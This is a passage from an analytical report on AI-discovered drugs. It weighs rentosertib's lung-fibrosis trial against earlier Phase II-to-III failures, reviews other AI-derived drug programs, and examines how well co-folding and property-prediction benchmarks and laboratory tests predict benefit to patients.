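How far should all this move someone who started out skeptical? Suppose that before the trial they expected rentosertib to beat placebo by 20 mL over 12 weeks, give or take 40 mL (one standard deviation). The trial's estimate has a standard error of about 66 mL, so it gets a weight of

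$$\frac{40^2}{40^2 + 66^2} \approx 0.27$$

and the updated estimate is 20 + 0.27 × 98.7, or about 46 mL. The skeptic should become more hopeful about TNIK, but should expect less than half the benefit that the trial appeared to show.

### Markers of aging

In September 2026 Insilico published a second analysis of the same trial, this time about whether rentosertib slows aging. In *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, Zhavoronkov and his colleagues applied six "aging clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood, to samples from 42 of the 71 patients. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, patients on the drug had lower estimated ages than those on placebo on all six clocks. The largest effect was in the group taking 30 mg twice a day, whose estimated ages after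 four weeks were 2.7 to 3.5 years lower than expected on the clocks trained to predict age.

The chemist Michael Levitt found the agreement between the clocks more convincing than the size of the effect, because different teams had built them from different data. The agreement makes a flaw in one clock an unlikely explanation. It makes chance differences between the patients no less likely, because all six clocks used blood from the same 42 people, about ten in each group.

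The journal's referees raised several other problems. At the start of the trial, the clocks' estimates differed from patients' real ages by 5.4 to 16.2 years. On many clocks the effect had shrunk by week 12, when the improvement in FVC was measured, and the dose with the largest effect on the clocks was not the one that helped the lungs most. The analysis also covered only patients who completed the trial without a severe side effect forcing them to stop, so it left out some of those the drug suited least.

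The most basic objection is that IPF itself changes many proteins in the blood, so a drug that treats the lungs could lower the age these clocks estimate without slowing aging anywhere else. Zhavoronkov and his co-authors replied that changes in FVC and in estimated age were only weakly correlated, which counts a little against this explanation. They accepted that a definite claim about aging would need a trial in people without IPF. Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, went further in public, speaking of saving "more lifetimes than humanity lost in all the wars ever fought". There is not yet a trial designed to test that claim. The analysis also adds little to the case for TNIK as a target in IPF.

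### Earlier drugs for lung scarring

*The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Spagnolo and Maher, 2024) describes three drugs that looked good in Phase II and then failed in Phase III. None of them was discovered by AI, so they provide a baseline for how reliable a promising Phase II result like rentosertib's usually is in this disease.

| Drug | Phase II trial | Change in FVC, drug vs. placebo | Phase III patients | Change in FVC over about a year, drug vs. placebo |
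|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | 23 patients, 12 weeks | +25 vs. −70 mL | 1,306 in two trials | −125 vs. −147 mL; −174 vs. −177 mL |
| Zinpentraxin alfa | 117 patients, 28 weeks | −2.5 vs. −4.8 points | 664 | −236 vs. −215 mL |
| Pamrevlumab | 103 patients, 48 weeks | −2.9 vs. −7.2 points | 356 | −260 vs. −330 mL |
| Nerandomilast | 147 patients, 12 weeks | +6 vs. −82 mL | 1,177 | −115 vs. −184 mL |
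| Rentosertib | 71 patients, 12 weeks | +98 vs. −20 mL | 320 planned | Not yet known |

(Points are percentage points of the FVC expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Ziritaxestat and nerandomilast figures are for the higher dose in Phase III, and nerandomilast's Phase II figures are for patients taking no other drug for IPF.)

Ziritaxestat is the closest precedent for rentosertib. Its Phase IIa trial also lasted 12 weeks, and *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment* gives a difference from placebo of 95 mL, not far below rentosertib's 119 mL. In the two Phase III trials, the differences were 23 mL and 3 mL. *Ziritaxestat, a Novel Autotaxin Inhibitor, and Lung Function in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Maher, Ford and colleagues, 2023) reports that 8.9% of patients on the higher dose died, compared with 5.5% on placebo. The sponsor stopped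 both trials early.

Zinpentraxin alfa failed for a different reason. Its Phase II result looked strong. *Long-term evaluation of the safety and efficacy of recombinant human pentraxin-2* reports a p-value of 0.001 for FVC and says that patients on the drug also kept more of their walking ability. Researchers who reanalyzed the Phase II data after the Phase III failure found that three patients with extreme readings had produced the apparent effect on FVC. Two of them were on placebo and had losses equivalent to more than 2,000 mL a year. Without the three outliers, the drug and placebo groups declined at about the same rate. *Emerging Concepts in Therapeutic Interventions for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the drug group did slightly worse than the placebo group in Phase III.

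Pamrevlumab's Phase II trial was longer, at 48 weeks, but only 78 of its 103 patients completed it, according to *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a review of treatments. Spagnolo and Maher suggest that the way missing data are handled can distort the apparent effect in trials of this size. That is also a concern for rentosertib, because a third of the top-dose group dropped out of its trial.

A longer trial can confirm a 12-week result, as happened with nerandomilast. In its Phase II trial, the difference from placebo in FVC change was 88 mL in patients taking no other IPF drug and 62 mL in the rest. AJMC (2025) reports that the drug then significantly slowed the loss of FVC over 52 weeks, with a difference of 69 mL at the higher dose, although 78% of the patients were already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone.

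Part of the shrinkage in a drug's effect between Phase II and Phase III is predictable, because companies advance drugs that had good Phase II results, and a good result in a small trial is usually partly luck. The smaller the trial, the more of the result luck can account for, so it makes sense that ziritaxestat's 23-patient trial was more misleading than nerandomilast's 147-patient trial. Rentosertib's comparison of 18 patients with 17 is closer in size to ziritaxestat's trial.

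Rentosertib's trial was better designed than ziritaxestat's Phase IIa trial in one respect, because it allowed patients to take nintedanib. The possible liver problem with that combination therefore came to light early. Ziritaxestat turned out to raise the level of nintedanib in the blood, which Spagnolo and Maher consider a likely contributor to ziritaxestat's failure. Its Phase IIa trial could not have revealed any effect of this on patients because they were not allowed to take nintedanib.

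### What the lung failures refuted

Ziritaxestat seems at first to clearly refute a target claim. The drug blocks autotaxin, an enzyme that helps produce LPA, a molecule that promotes scarring. Blood levels of LPA fell by up to about 90% in Phase IIa, and they fell again in most patients in Phase III. The drug therefore reached its target, but there was still no benefit, even with more than 1,300 people taking part. Apart from the drug's interaction with nintedanib, it is hard to find a reason to discount this result.

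Yet giving up on LPA would have been a mistake. Bristol Myers Squibb tried blocking one of the receptors that LPA acts on. Its first compound, BMS-986020, slowed the loss of FVC over 26 weeks, but *Beyond attenuation* reports that the company stopped the trial because of raised liver enzymes and three cases of gallbladder inflammation. Later work indicated that blocking the receptor did not cause these side effects. The company made another compound for the same receptor, admilparant. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that admilparant met its main FVC endpoint in October 2026 in a Phase III trial of about 1,255 people.

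The failure of BMS-986020 therefore ruled out the molecule without ruling out its target. Ziritaxestat's failure was strong evidence against blocking autotaxin, but not against the broader idea that LPA drives scarring. Oddly, 60 mg of admilparant worked while 120 mg missed statistical significance, and the company has not yet published the size of either effect.

In Phase III, pamrevlumab beat placebo by 70 mL, almost the same as nerandomilast's 69 mL, but people remember pamrevlumab as a failure and nerandomilast as a success. The main difference is how precise the estimates are. *Pulmonary Fibrosis and Diabetes Mellitus* gives an interval of −60 to 190 mL for pamrevlumab, whose trial had 356 patients to nerandomilast's 1,177. That result fits either a useless drug or one as good as nerandomilast. The trial's other measurements showed no clear benefit either, so abandoning pamrevlumab was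 reasonable, but the claim about its target was never really refuted.

### What rentosertib's Phase III trial can settle

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had dosed the first patient in rentosertib's Phase III trial. The company plans to enroll 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. Respiratory Therapy, a trade magazine, reports that the trial covers 47 centers in China and that its primary endpoint is the yearly rate of FVC decline.

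Unlike 12 weeks, a year is long enough to show whether an early gain lasts. FVC is still a surrogate endpoint, but a fairly good one. Spagnolo and Maher cite an analysis of ten IPF trials in which each 2.5% relative drop in FVC over three months was associated with a 15% higher risk of death.

The trial is on the small side, however. The team behind ziritaxestat's Phase III trials calculated that 250 patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 80 mL. If Insilico splits its patients evenly, it will have 160 per group. With similar variation between patients, the difference it could detect with the same reliability is

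$$80 \times \sqrt{\frac{250}{160}} = 100 \text{ mL}$$

If rentosertib is only as effective as nerandomilast, the trial has about a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. A clear success would be the strongest confirmation yet of a target proposed by AI, and would also support the molecule. A failure would be harder to interpret. If FVC fell equally in both groups and blood tests showed that the drug had blocked TNIK, that would cast serious doubt on the target claim. If the drug group lost 60 or 70 mL less FVC but the difference wasn't statistically significant, the result would resemble pamrevlumab's.

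All the patients in both trials are in China. Insilico argues, based on scans and clinical data, that the Phase IIa patients resembled IPF patients elsewhere. It has also been running a similar Phase IIa trial in the United States, with 60 planned participants.

### BEN-2293 and VRG50635, two targets from AI

BEN-2293 is the clearest case of a drug that failed after its target was proposed with AI. BenevolentAI, the company that suggested baricitinib for COVID-19, used its software to look for treatments for atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. The company chose the Trk receptors, which respond to nerve growth factors, and predicted that blocking all three would relieve both itch and inflammation. It then developed BEN-2293, an ointment designed to block them.

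In April 2023 the company reported results from a Phase IIa trial in which 91 people with mild to moderate eczema used the ointment or a placebo for four weeks. The trial met its primary endpoint, safety, but the drug did no better than placebo against itch or inflammation. Buntz counts the drug among the field's early high-profile failures.

This result is fairly strong evidence against the target claim. An ointment goes straight onto the diseased tissue, so poor exposure is a less likely explanation than it would be with a pill, and itch can change within days. The trial was also more than twice as big as the comparison behind rentosertib's FVC result. Too little of the drug may still have got through the skin to block the receptors fully, or it might have helped people with more severe eczema. But if BenevolentAI had believed either explanation, it would have had reason to run another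 trial, and it instead stopped developing the drug for eczema.

Verge Genomics took a similar approach to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The company searched data from patients' nervous tissue and proposed the enzyme PIKfyve as a target. Academic researchers had linked PIKfyve to ALS in 2018 through experiments on nerve cells grown from patients, so two independent lines of evidence supported the target. Verge's PIKfyve blocker, VRG50635, did well in healthy volunteers.

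The drug then failed in an early trial in people with ALS. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists this among the field's most prominent setbacks. A marker that should have improved got worse. Unless this was noise, it suggests the drug may have been doing harm, which is worse for the program than a flat result. The trial doesn't show whether any harm came from blocking PIKfyve or from something else the compound did. Testing another way of lowering PIKfyve could help answer this. The claim that PIKfyve is a good target for treating ALS is now weaker, though an early study is too small to refute it.

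### REC-994 and REC-4881, two new uses

Recursion, an AI company based in Utah, finds drugs by photographing cells. Researchers switch off a gene to imitate a disease, and software learns how the sick cells look different from healthy ones. They then add compounds to find any that make the sick cells look normal again. This method can suggest a new use for a compound even if no one knows which protein is involved.

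Recursion's founders found REC-994 with an early version of this method. They screened about 2,000 compounds and identified a known antioxidant as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain that can cause seizures and strokes. The condition had no approved drug. In a Phase II trial, 62 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The drug met the primary endpoint, which was again safety. Brain scans showed a trend toward smaller lesions at the higher dose, but neither patients nor their doctors reported any improvement in symptoms.

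Recursion presented the imaging result as encouraging in September 2024. In May 2025 it dropped the drug because the trend had not lasted in patients who kept taking it. The first result was probably a chance difference between small groups, which could also explain rentosertib's FVC result.

The failure counts against the claim that REC-994 treats this disease, but it is harder to tell which part of the reasoning was wrong. The cells may have been a poor model of the disease, the treated cells may have looked normal without working normally, or too little of the compound may have reached the lesions. When an AI system proposes a drug without naming a target, even a well-run trial can't refute a specific claim about the biology.

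Recursion's current hope is REC-4881, a drug for familial adenomatous polyposis. People with this disease inherit a faulty copy of the APC gene and grow hundreds of polyps in the colon, some of which will turn into cancer unless surgeons remove the colon. Recursion's screen suggested that a drug blocking MEK, a pair of enzymes that promote cell growth, could counteract the loss of APC. Recursion licensed REC-4881, a MEK blocker, from Takeda, which had already developed it for cancer.

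By December 2025 Recursion had results from 12 patients after 13 weeks of treatment. The total size of their polyps fell by a median of 43%, and it fell in nine of the 12. Of 11 patients examined again 12 weeks after stopping the drug, nine still had fewer or smaller polyps than at the start. Side effects, mostly rashes, were typical of drugs that block MEK.

The trial had no control group, which matters less here than it would in IPF. If polyps were equally likely to grow or shrink on their own, at least nine of 12 patients would improve about 7% of the time. Untreated polyps usually grow, so chance is a less likely explanation than that figure suggests. Still, a doctor who knows the patient is taking the drug may measure polyps as slightly smaller than they are, and companies tend to announce results when they look favorable. The evidence that REC-4881 shrinks polyps is decent, but nobody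 has tested whether it can prevent cancer or delay surgery. The result is also only weak evidence about the screening method's reliability, because the same method produced REC-994.

### DSP-1181 and SGR-2921, two molecules for known targets

DSP-1181 became famous for the speed of its discovery. The British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma said they had found it in under 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years. It was meant to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by activating a serotonin receptor that researchers had studied for decades, so the AI's claim was about the molecule rather than the target.

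Chemists soon questioned how original the molecule was. Its framework resembles that of haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug from the 1950s, and many other compounds share it. Small changes to a framework can greatly alter what a drug does, so the design isn't worthless, but adapting a known framework looks easier than inventing a new kind of molecule. The companies dropped DSP-1181 after Phase I and gave few details. The program confirmed that AI can help chemists reach a clinical trial quickly. Because it never reached Phase II, it provided no evidence about the target, and without the data we can't tell whether the compound was bad or just not good enough to justify more spending.

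Schrödinger ended its SGR-2921 program in August 2025 after two patients in a Phase I trial died and the drug was thought to have contributed to their deaths. The company had used physics-based simulation and machine learning to design the drug to block CDC7, an enzyme that cells need to copy their DNA. The trial enrolled people with acute myeloid leukemia that had returned or resisted other treatment. Schrödinger said there had been signs of activity against the leukemia, but that it no longer saw a good way to combine the drug with others.

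That refutes the claim about the molecule for these patients at the doses used. It may also count against the target, CDC7. Healthy cells copy their DNA too, so blocking CDC7 may be dangerous with any compound, in which case a better molecule would not help. But if the harm came from some other effect of this compound, a molecule without that effect might succeed, as admilparant did after BMS-986020.

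None of the drugs in the table below has passed Phase III. Zasocitinib and baricitinib have, but AI proposed only the molecule for zasocitinib and only the new use for baricitinib.

| Drug and disease | What AI contributed | Strongest test passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Target and molecule | Phase IIa, for safety | Target claim plausible but unconfirmed, liver safety still open |
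| BEN-2293, eczema | Target | Phase IIa, for safety | Fairly strong evidence against the target claim |
| VRG50635, ALS | Target | Phase I in healthy volunteers | Target claim weakened, molecule abandoned |
| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | New use | Phase II, for safety | New use unsupported after an early signal faded |
| REC-4881, inherited colon polyps | New use | None with a control group | Promising for shrinking polyps, untested for preventing cancer |
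| DSP-1181, obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Entry into Phase I | Fast discovery, but the business case failed and the target went untested |
| SGR-2921, leukemia | Molecule | Entry into Phase I | Molecule failed on safety, target undecided |

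## How well computer benchmarks and laboratory tests predict benefit to patients

In Recursion's laboratory, REC-994 made diseased cells look healthy again, but patients who took it for a year felt no better. Most AI systems for drug discovery learn from indirect measures of benefit, such as how cells look, because trials are too slow and expensive to supply much training data. Researchers often compare these systems on *in-silico benchmarks*, which test a model against stored data without new experiments.

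A model can get the top score on a benchmark without making drugs any more likely to succeed in trials. Its score may be inflated because the test questions resemble its training examples, which better benchmarks can fix. They can't fix the other possible problem, which is that the model's skill is real but only weakly related to whether patients get better.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most small-molecule drugs work by binding to a pocket on the target protein. Pose benchmarks test whether a model can predict where in the pocket a molecule sits and which way it faces. The right answer usually comes from X-ray crystallography. By convention, a prediction is correct if the molecule's atoms are within about 2 ångströms of their true positions, slightly more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

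Affinity benchmarks test predictions of how tightly a molecule binds. Other benchmarks cover properties of the molecule itself, such as toxicity or how it divides between fat and water, which affects how well the body absorbs it.

Only a tiny fraction of the molecules known to bind proteins, called *ligands*, have become drugs. A model could correctly predict how every ligand fits a protein and how tightly it binds, even if that protein plays no part in the disease.

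### Test questions that resemble the training data

The best-known pose predictors are *co-folding* models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Given a protein's sequence and a molecule's chemical structure, they predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. They are trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures. Developers usually train on structures from before a certain date and test on later ones. But the blog post *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* points out that crystallographers often deposit structures that are similar or even identical to earlier ones. A model can then do well on the test by reproducing structures it memorized in training. This overlap between training and test data is called *data leakage*.

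Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested how much the performance of four leading co-folding models depends on similarity to their training data. Their test set, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes (proteins with their bound molecules) released after the models' training cutoff. They scored each complex from 0 to 100 for similarity to its closest match in the training data, based on how well the two pockets matched and how far the two molecules overlapped. All four models did worse as similarity fell. *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* describes the decline as almost linear and notes that below a similarity of 80, the models fall clearly short of the 80–90% success rates reported in most co-folding papers.

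The unfamiliar complexes do not seem to be harder in themselves. Škrinjar and colleagues tested a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a molecule into a protein of known shape. When they gave it the correct shape, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. They also tried copying the molecule's position from the closest training example. On the most familiar complexes, this crude method came fairly close to AlphaFold 3.

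PoseBusters, a widely used older benchmark, is especially vulnerable because 87% of its complexes have a similarity above 50, compared with about 75% in Runs N' Poses. A model that gets 90% of these familiar complexes right but only 30% of the others would score 82% on PoseBusters and 75% on Runs N' Poses. For a team working on an entirely new kind of pocket, it would be right 30% of the time.

*Pearl* (2025), which introduces a newer model, reports a success rate of 85.2% on Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. An average can rise this much or nearly so without any progress on unfamiliar complexes. If the hypothetical model improved from 90% to 98% on familiar complexes and stayed at 30% on the rest, its average would rise from 75% to 81%. To judge a new model, readers need its success rate at each level of similarity.

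More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Boltz-2, a later co-folding model, was trained on two more years of structures than its predecessor, adding over 25,000 entries. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this made more of the test complexes similar to ones in the training data but didn't seem to improve accuracy on the dissimilar ones.

*Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* also describes an experiment by Matthew Masters and colleagues, which suggests that the models may not be relying on physics. The researchers replaced every amino acid near a bound molecule with a bulky one, which should have crowded the molecule out of the pocket. AlphaFold 3 still put it in nearly the same place. In one protein the error rose only from 1.1 to 1.6 ångströms. They tested just three proteins with an early version of the software, so the result points to a possible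 problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Benchmarks for binding affinity have had the same problem. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* reports that overlap between a standard training database and its associated benchmark had severely inflated the scores of deep-learning models. The leading models' scores dropped substantially when the researchers retrained them without the overlap, but the researchers' own model kept its high score on the cleaned data.

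### A better result on new molecules

Memorized training data can't fully explain how well these models predict poses. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) had an unusually good test set for *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They used hundreds of unpublished structures from their own antiviral program, which showed molecules bound to Mac1, a protein from the COVID-19 virus. On the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and another co-folding model, Chai-1, got about 70% of the poses right, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for conventional docking. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a molecule resembled one in its training data.

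The two teams measured familiarity differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Runs N' Poses. Kim and colleagues compared the molecules' chemical structures. Škrinjar and colleagues found that such comparisons miss cases in which molecules that look different bind similar pockets in nearly the same way. Public databases also held up to 326 of the Mac1 team's earlier molecules before the models' training cutoffs, so the pocket was familiar even when the molecule was new. AlphaFold 3 also missed all 20 cases in which a loop of the protein swung open.

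Both results can be true if co-folding works well for a new molecule in a well-studied pocket and much less reliably for a new way of binding. Whether that is good enough depends on the project. People who develop these models tend to think most drug discovery involves well-studied targets, while many others in the field think most of the effort goes into new ones.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the models could pick out real binders among hundreds of molecules that docking had proposed for three other proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence in its poses was less useful for this than docking scores or Boltz-2's affinity predictions. In the Mac1 data, Boltz-2's affinity predictions tracked measured potency best, but they had no correlation with whether the model's docked pose was correct. Success at predicting poses therefore didn't reliably extend even to predicting whether a molecule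 binds.

### Predictions at the edge of the data

Drug designers want molecules that are better than the ones they already have, so they often need predictions about values outside the range of the training data. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models make such predictions. For each of ten molecular properties, they held back the molecules with the most unusual values, trained models on the rest, and compared the errors on unusual molecules with those on ordinary ones. Across more than 150 combinations of model and task, no model did well on all the tasks, and even the best one had an average error three times as large on the unusual molecules as on the ordinary ones.

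When the models failed, they often correctly identified a molecule as having an extreme value but predicted a value no more extreme than those in their training data.

Antoniuk and colleagues also tested three chemistry models that companies and universities had pretrained on very large collections of molecules. Pretraining cut the average error on ordinary molecules by 12% to 35%, depending on the model, but made no significant difference on unusual ones. A conventional leaderboard would show only the improvement on ordinary molecules.

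BOOM did not test toxicity, so the threefold figure shouldn't be applied to it. The ten main tasks involve predicting physical and quantum-chemical properties such as density and heat capacity, and some models extrapolated quite well on those two. The researchers also added a set of 4,200 laboratory measurements of how compounds divide between an oily liquid and water, which matters more for drugs.

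### Predictive validity

How much a model's good score on a benchmark with no leakage helps patients depends on the benchmark's *predictive validity*, meaning how closely the result of an early test tracks benefit in patients. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) treats predictive validity as a correlation and uses it to explain why the industry got fewer and fewer new drugs for its money between 1950 and 2010, the decline that OpenAI also cites. This happened even though making and testing molecules became much more efficient. The number of molecules that a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of testing them against proteins has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

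A short calculation adapted from their model shows how this could happen. Let $Y$ be a candidate's score on the early test and $B$ its benefit to patients, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that they are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are related by a straight line plus random scatter) with correlation $r$. Candidates with a score of $y$ then have an average benefit of $r\,y$. If a team tests $N$ candidates and picks the one with the highest score, its expected benefit is

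$$E[B_{\text{chosen}}] = r \times E[\max(Y_1, \dots, Y_N)]$$

The expected maximum is about 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. It grows slowly, because very high scores are rare.

| Correlation with benefit | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |

At a correlation of 0.3, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected gain from 0.75 to 1.16 standard deviations. Raising the correlation to 0.5 gives a gain of 1.25 with 100 candidates. A team using a test at 0.3 would need about 40,000 candidates to match that.

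Scannell and Bosley used a different measure, the share of chosen candidates that are real successes, but it leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose the best 1% of candidates would succeed in patients. If the correlation between the early test and results in patients is 0.3, about 6% of the top 1% on that test would be real successes. Accepting only the top 0.01%, which takes 100 times as much testing, raises this to about 12%. Keeping the cutoff at 1% but raising the correlation to 0.5 gives about 13%. Over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in the correlation mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates tested. They suspect that many drug researchers would dismiss a change of 0.1 as noise.

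An AI benchmark is often one step further from the patient, because the model predicts the result of a laboratory test and the laboratory test predicts benefit. If the model's score contains no information about benefit beyond what the laboratory test would reveal, the correlations multiply:

$$r_{\text{model, benefit}} = r_{\text{model, lab}} \times r_{\text{lab, benefit}}$$

If a laboratory test has a correlation of 0.3 with benefit to patients, a new model that raised the correlation with that test from 0.6 to 0.9 would be a very large improvement on a benchmark, but its correlation with benefit would rise only from 0.18 to 0.27. The gain from picking the best of 100 candidates would rise from 0.45 to 0.68 standard deviations. With a model that predicted the test perfectly, the gain would be 0.75 at most.

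Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can lower the share of good choices if the second test mostly repeats the first and has little relation to benefit to patients. Two AI models that agree may therefore be no more trustworthy than one, particularly if they learned from the same data.

### What the calculation leaves out

For most tests, nobody knows $r$. Measuring it well would require giving people many compounds, including those that did badly in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley accept that estimates will be educated guesses at best, so the values 0.3 and 0.5 are only illustrations. They repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

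The calculation also assumes that the correlation is the same at every score. That may be wrong, because BOOM found that models made their largest errors on unusual molecules. The top-scoring compound among a million candidates may well be one whose score is badly wrong, so the right-hand column of the table is probably too optimistic. It is also too optimistic if the candidates are closely related, because 10,000 variants of one molecule offer much less choice than 10,000 unrelated compounds.

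The main limitation for AI-designed molecules is that these gains are measured in standard deviations of benefit among the candidates. If all the candidates block the same protein and that protein doesn't drive the disease, they are all about equally useless. One standard deviation of benefit is then tiny, and choosing the best candidate gains almost nothing, however good the test. If the protein does drive the disease, differences in absorption, selectivity and safety can separate a useful drug from a useless one, so a better test helps a lot.

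### Where fewer failures would help most

In 2026, Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, and co-authors including Scannell and Shaywitz applied this way of thinking to AI in a Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. According to Shaywitz, they ask why AI is visible throughout the industry but not in its productivity statistics. Part of their answer is that so much of the work goes into finding ligands, long before Phase II, where the modeling mentioned earlier showed the largest potential gains.

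The same industry success rates as before make it easy to see why. Suppose some new method prevents a fifth of the failures in one phase:

| Where a fifth of failures disappear | Success rate there | Approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Unchanged | 7.9 |
| Phase I | 52% → 61.6% | 9.4 |
| Phase II | 28.9% → 43.1% | 11.8 |
| Phase III and review | 52.6% → 62.1% | 9.3 |
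| All of them | As above | 16.5 |

Improving Phase II yields the most approvals because that phase has the most failures to prevent. But the comparison depends on what counts as an equal improvement. If the method instead raised a phase's success rate by a fifth, the result would be 9.5 approvals whichever phase it applied to, and only the cost would differ.

In an essay published by the OECD, Szalay similarly estimates that cutting failures by 20% at every step would halve the total cost of a project. That is consistent with the last row, where approvals roughly double. But he adds that in the earliest stages of discovery, saving money by running fewer experiments matters more than reducing failures. AI that replaces laboratory work can therefore pay for itself even if trial results don't improve.

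The Perspective also explains why success in predicting protein structures is a poor guide to success with diseases. AlphaFold used data from decades of experiments with clear right answers, and proteins fold similarly enough across species that researchers could pool the data. Measurements of disease biology depend much more on experimental conditions. A compound may behave differently in another type of cell or at another concentration, and sometimes the same experiment gives a different result in another laboratory. Combining many such datasets can produce a large dataset that still predicts benefit to patients poorly. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, had already warned that drug data differ from data in other fields in both quantity and character.

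### Validating a model and validating the process around it

Even an accurate model may not change what a company does. Bender and his co-authors therefore distinguish *model validation*, which tests whether the predictions are right, from *process validation*, which tests whether using the model improves a project's decisions.

A common benchmark score can be the same for two models that differ in how many good compounds they rank at the top. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good compound above a randomly chosen bad one. In a list of 1,000 compounds, ten of them good, Model A scores 75% if it puts five of the good ones at the very top and scatters the other five evenly through the list. Model B gets the same score if it puts all ten about a quarter of the way down.

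Which model is better depends on how the team will use the list. If the team can make only 20 compounds, it should use Model A, which will give it five good ones, while Model B will give it none. If it wants to discard half of its compounds without losing any good ones, it should use Model B, because it would lose two or three with Model A.

Process validation also has to include the people who use the model. If chemists ignore a model's warnings, or would have dropped the same compounds anyway, the model adds nothing, however accurate it is. Shaywitz points to a similar argument about AI in hospitals by Tej Azad, Harlan Krumholz and Suchi Saria, who want researchers to test a tool with the users, information and constraints it will have in practice.

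Few of the benchmark results above come close to this standard. The Mac1 study comes closest because its molecules came from a real drug program, but the structures already existed when the models made their predictions. The study therefore shows what the models would have got right, but not whether chemists would have made better molecules with the models' help.

### What better molecules and faster cycles are worth

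Better molecules can still be valuable. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), a post on a biotech investment blog, argues that AI can help teams learn earlier, drop weak programs sooner and take better molecules into trials. It accepts that discovery usually takes only about the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more, and that better decisions may matter more than speed.

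Zasocitinib supports the argument about molecules because it beat an older pill aimed at the same enzyme. Many companies work on the same familiar targets, so there should be plenty of room for similar improvements.

Better molecules also make trials more informative, because a failed trial is stronger evidence against a target when the compound is known to act on it. A company with reliable molecules can abandon a wrong target after one failure instead of wondering whether to try another compound.

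Drug Target Review, a trade magazine, describes a group of papers from early 2026 in which researchers made AI-designed molecules and tested them in the laboratory. In one, a system called CAMPER designed a short protein fragment that kills *Staphylococcus* bacteria. A laboratory test is probably more informative about an infection than about a disease like Alzheimer's, since the bacteria in the dish cause the illness. But the test doesn't show whether the fragment is safe or can reach an infection inside the body.

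Faster discovery can just lengthen the queue for trials. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota. He cites the venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology but expects an abundance of new drug candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problems. Booth's prediction seems right if the additional candidates are no better than the old ones. If a company uses its larger supply to choose more carefully, it can send fewer and better drugs to Phase II, but how much better depends on how well its tests predict benefit to patients.

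### Raising predictive validity with human data

Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity may have fallen over time because good tests fall out of use. Once a test has led to effective treatments for a disease, researchers move on to other diseases. The diseases that remain are those without a good test, and researchers keep using bad tests because they have nothing better. On this view, AI companies are left with the hardest diseases and the least informative data. This hypothesis would explain why enormous gains in speed had so little effect.

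It also suggests that the problem can be fixed. Drug approvals began to rise around 2012, and Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise to better models of particular cancers and of rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Drugs with genetic support have a better record, which also suggests that the problem can be fixed.

Koller wants researchers to measure more human biology, especially how it responds to disturbance, and to have AI build models of particular diseases from the results. According to Shaywitz, Koller expects this to improve trials too, by showing sooner whether a drug has reached its target and which patients are likely to respond. That would be a large gain, because AI systems would get faster feedback on something close to benefit in patients. Researchers also don't have to understand a disease fully first. Shaywitz points out that a reliable pattern is useful even if it is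 unexplained, provided someone has shown that it predicts what happens to patients.

Showing that an early measurement predicts benefit to patients requires collecting both the measurement and later outcomes from the same patients, often across several drug programs. Scannell and Bosley propose comparing laboratory tests on standard sets of drugs whose effects in people are already known. The difficulty is partly financial, because a company can patent a new molecule and keep most of the profit, but a better test of whether drugs work may help its competitors just as much. Shaywitz therefore sees a role for public funders, disease foundations and groups of companies that agree to share the cost.

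## How much to trust the claims of AI scientists

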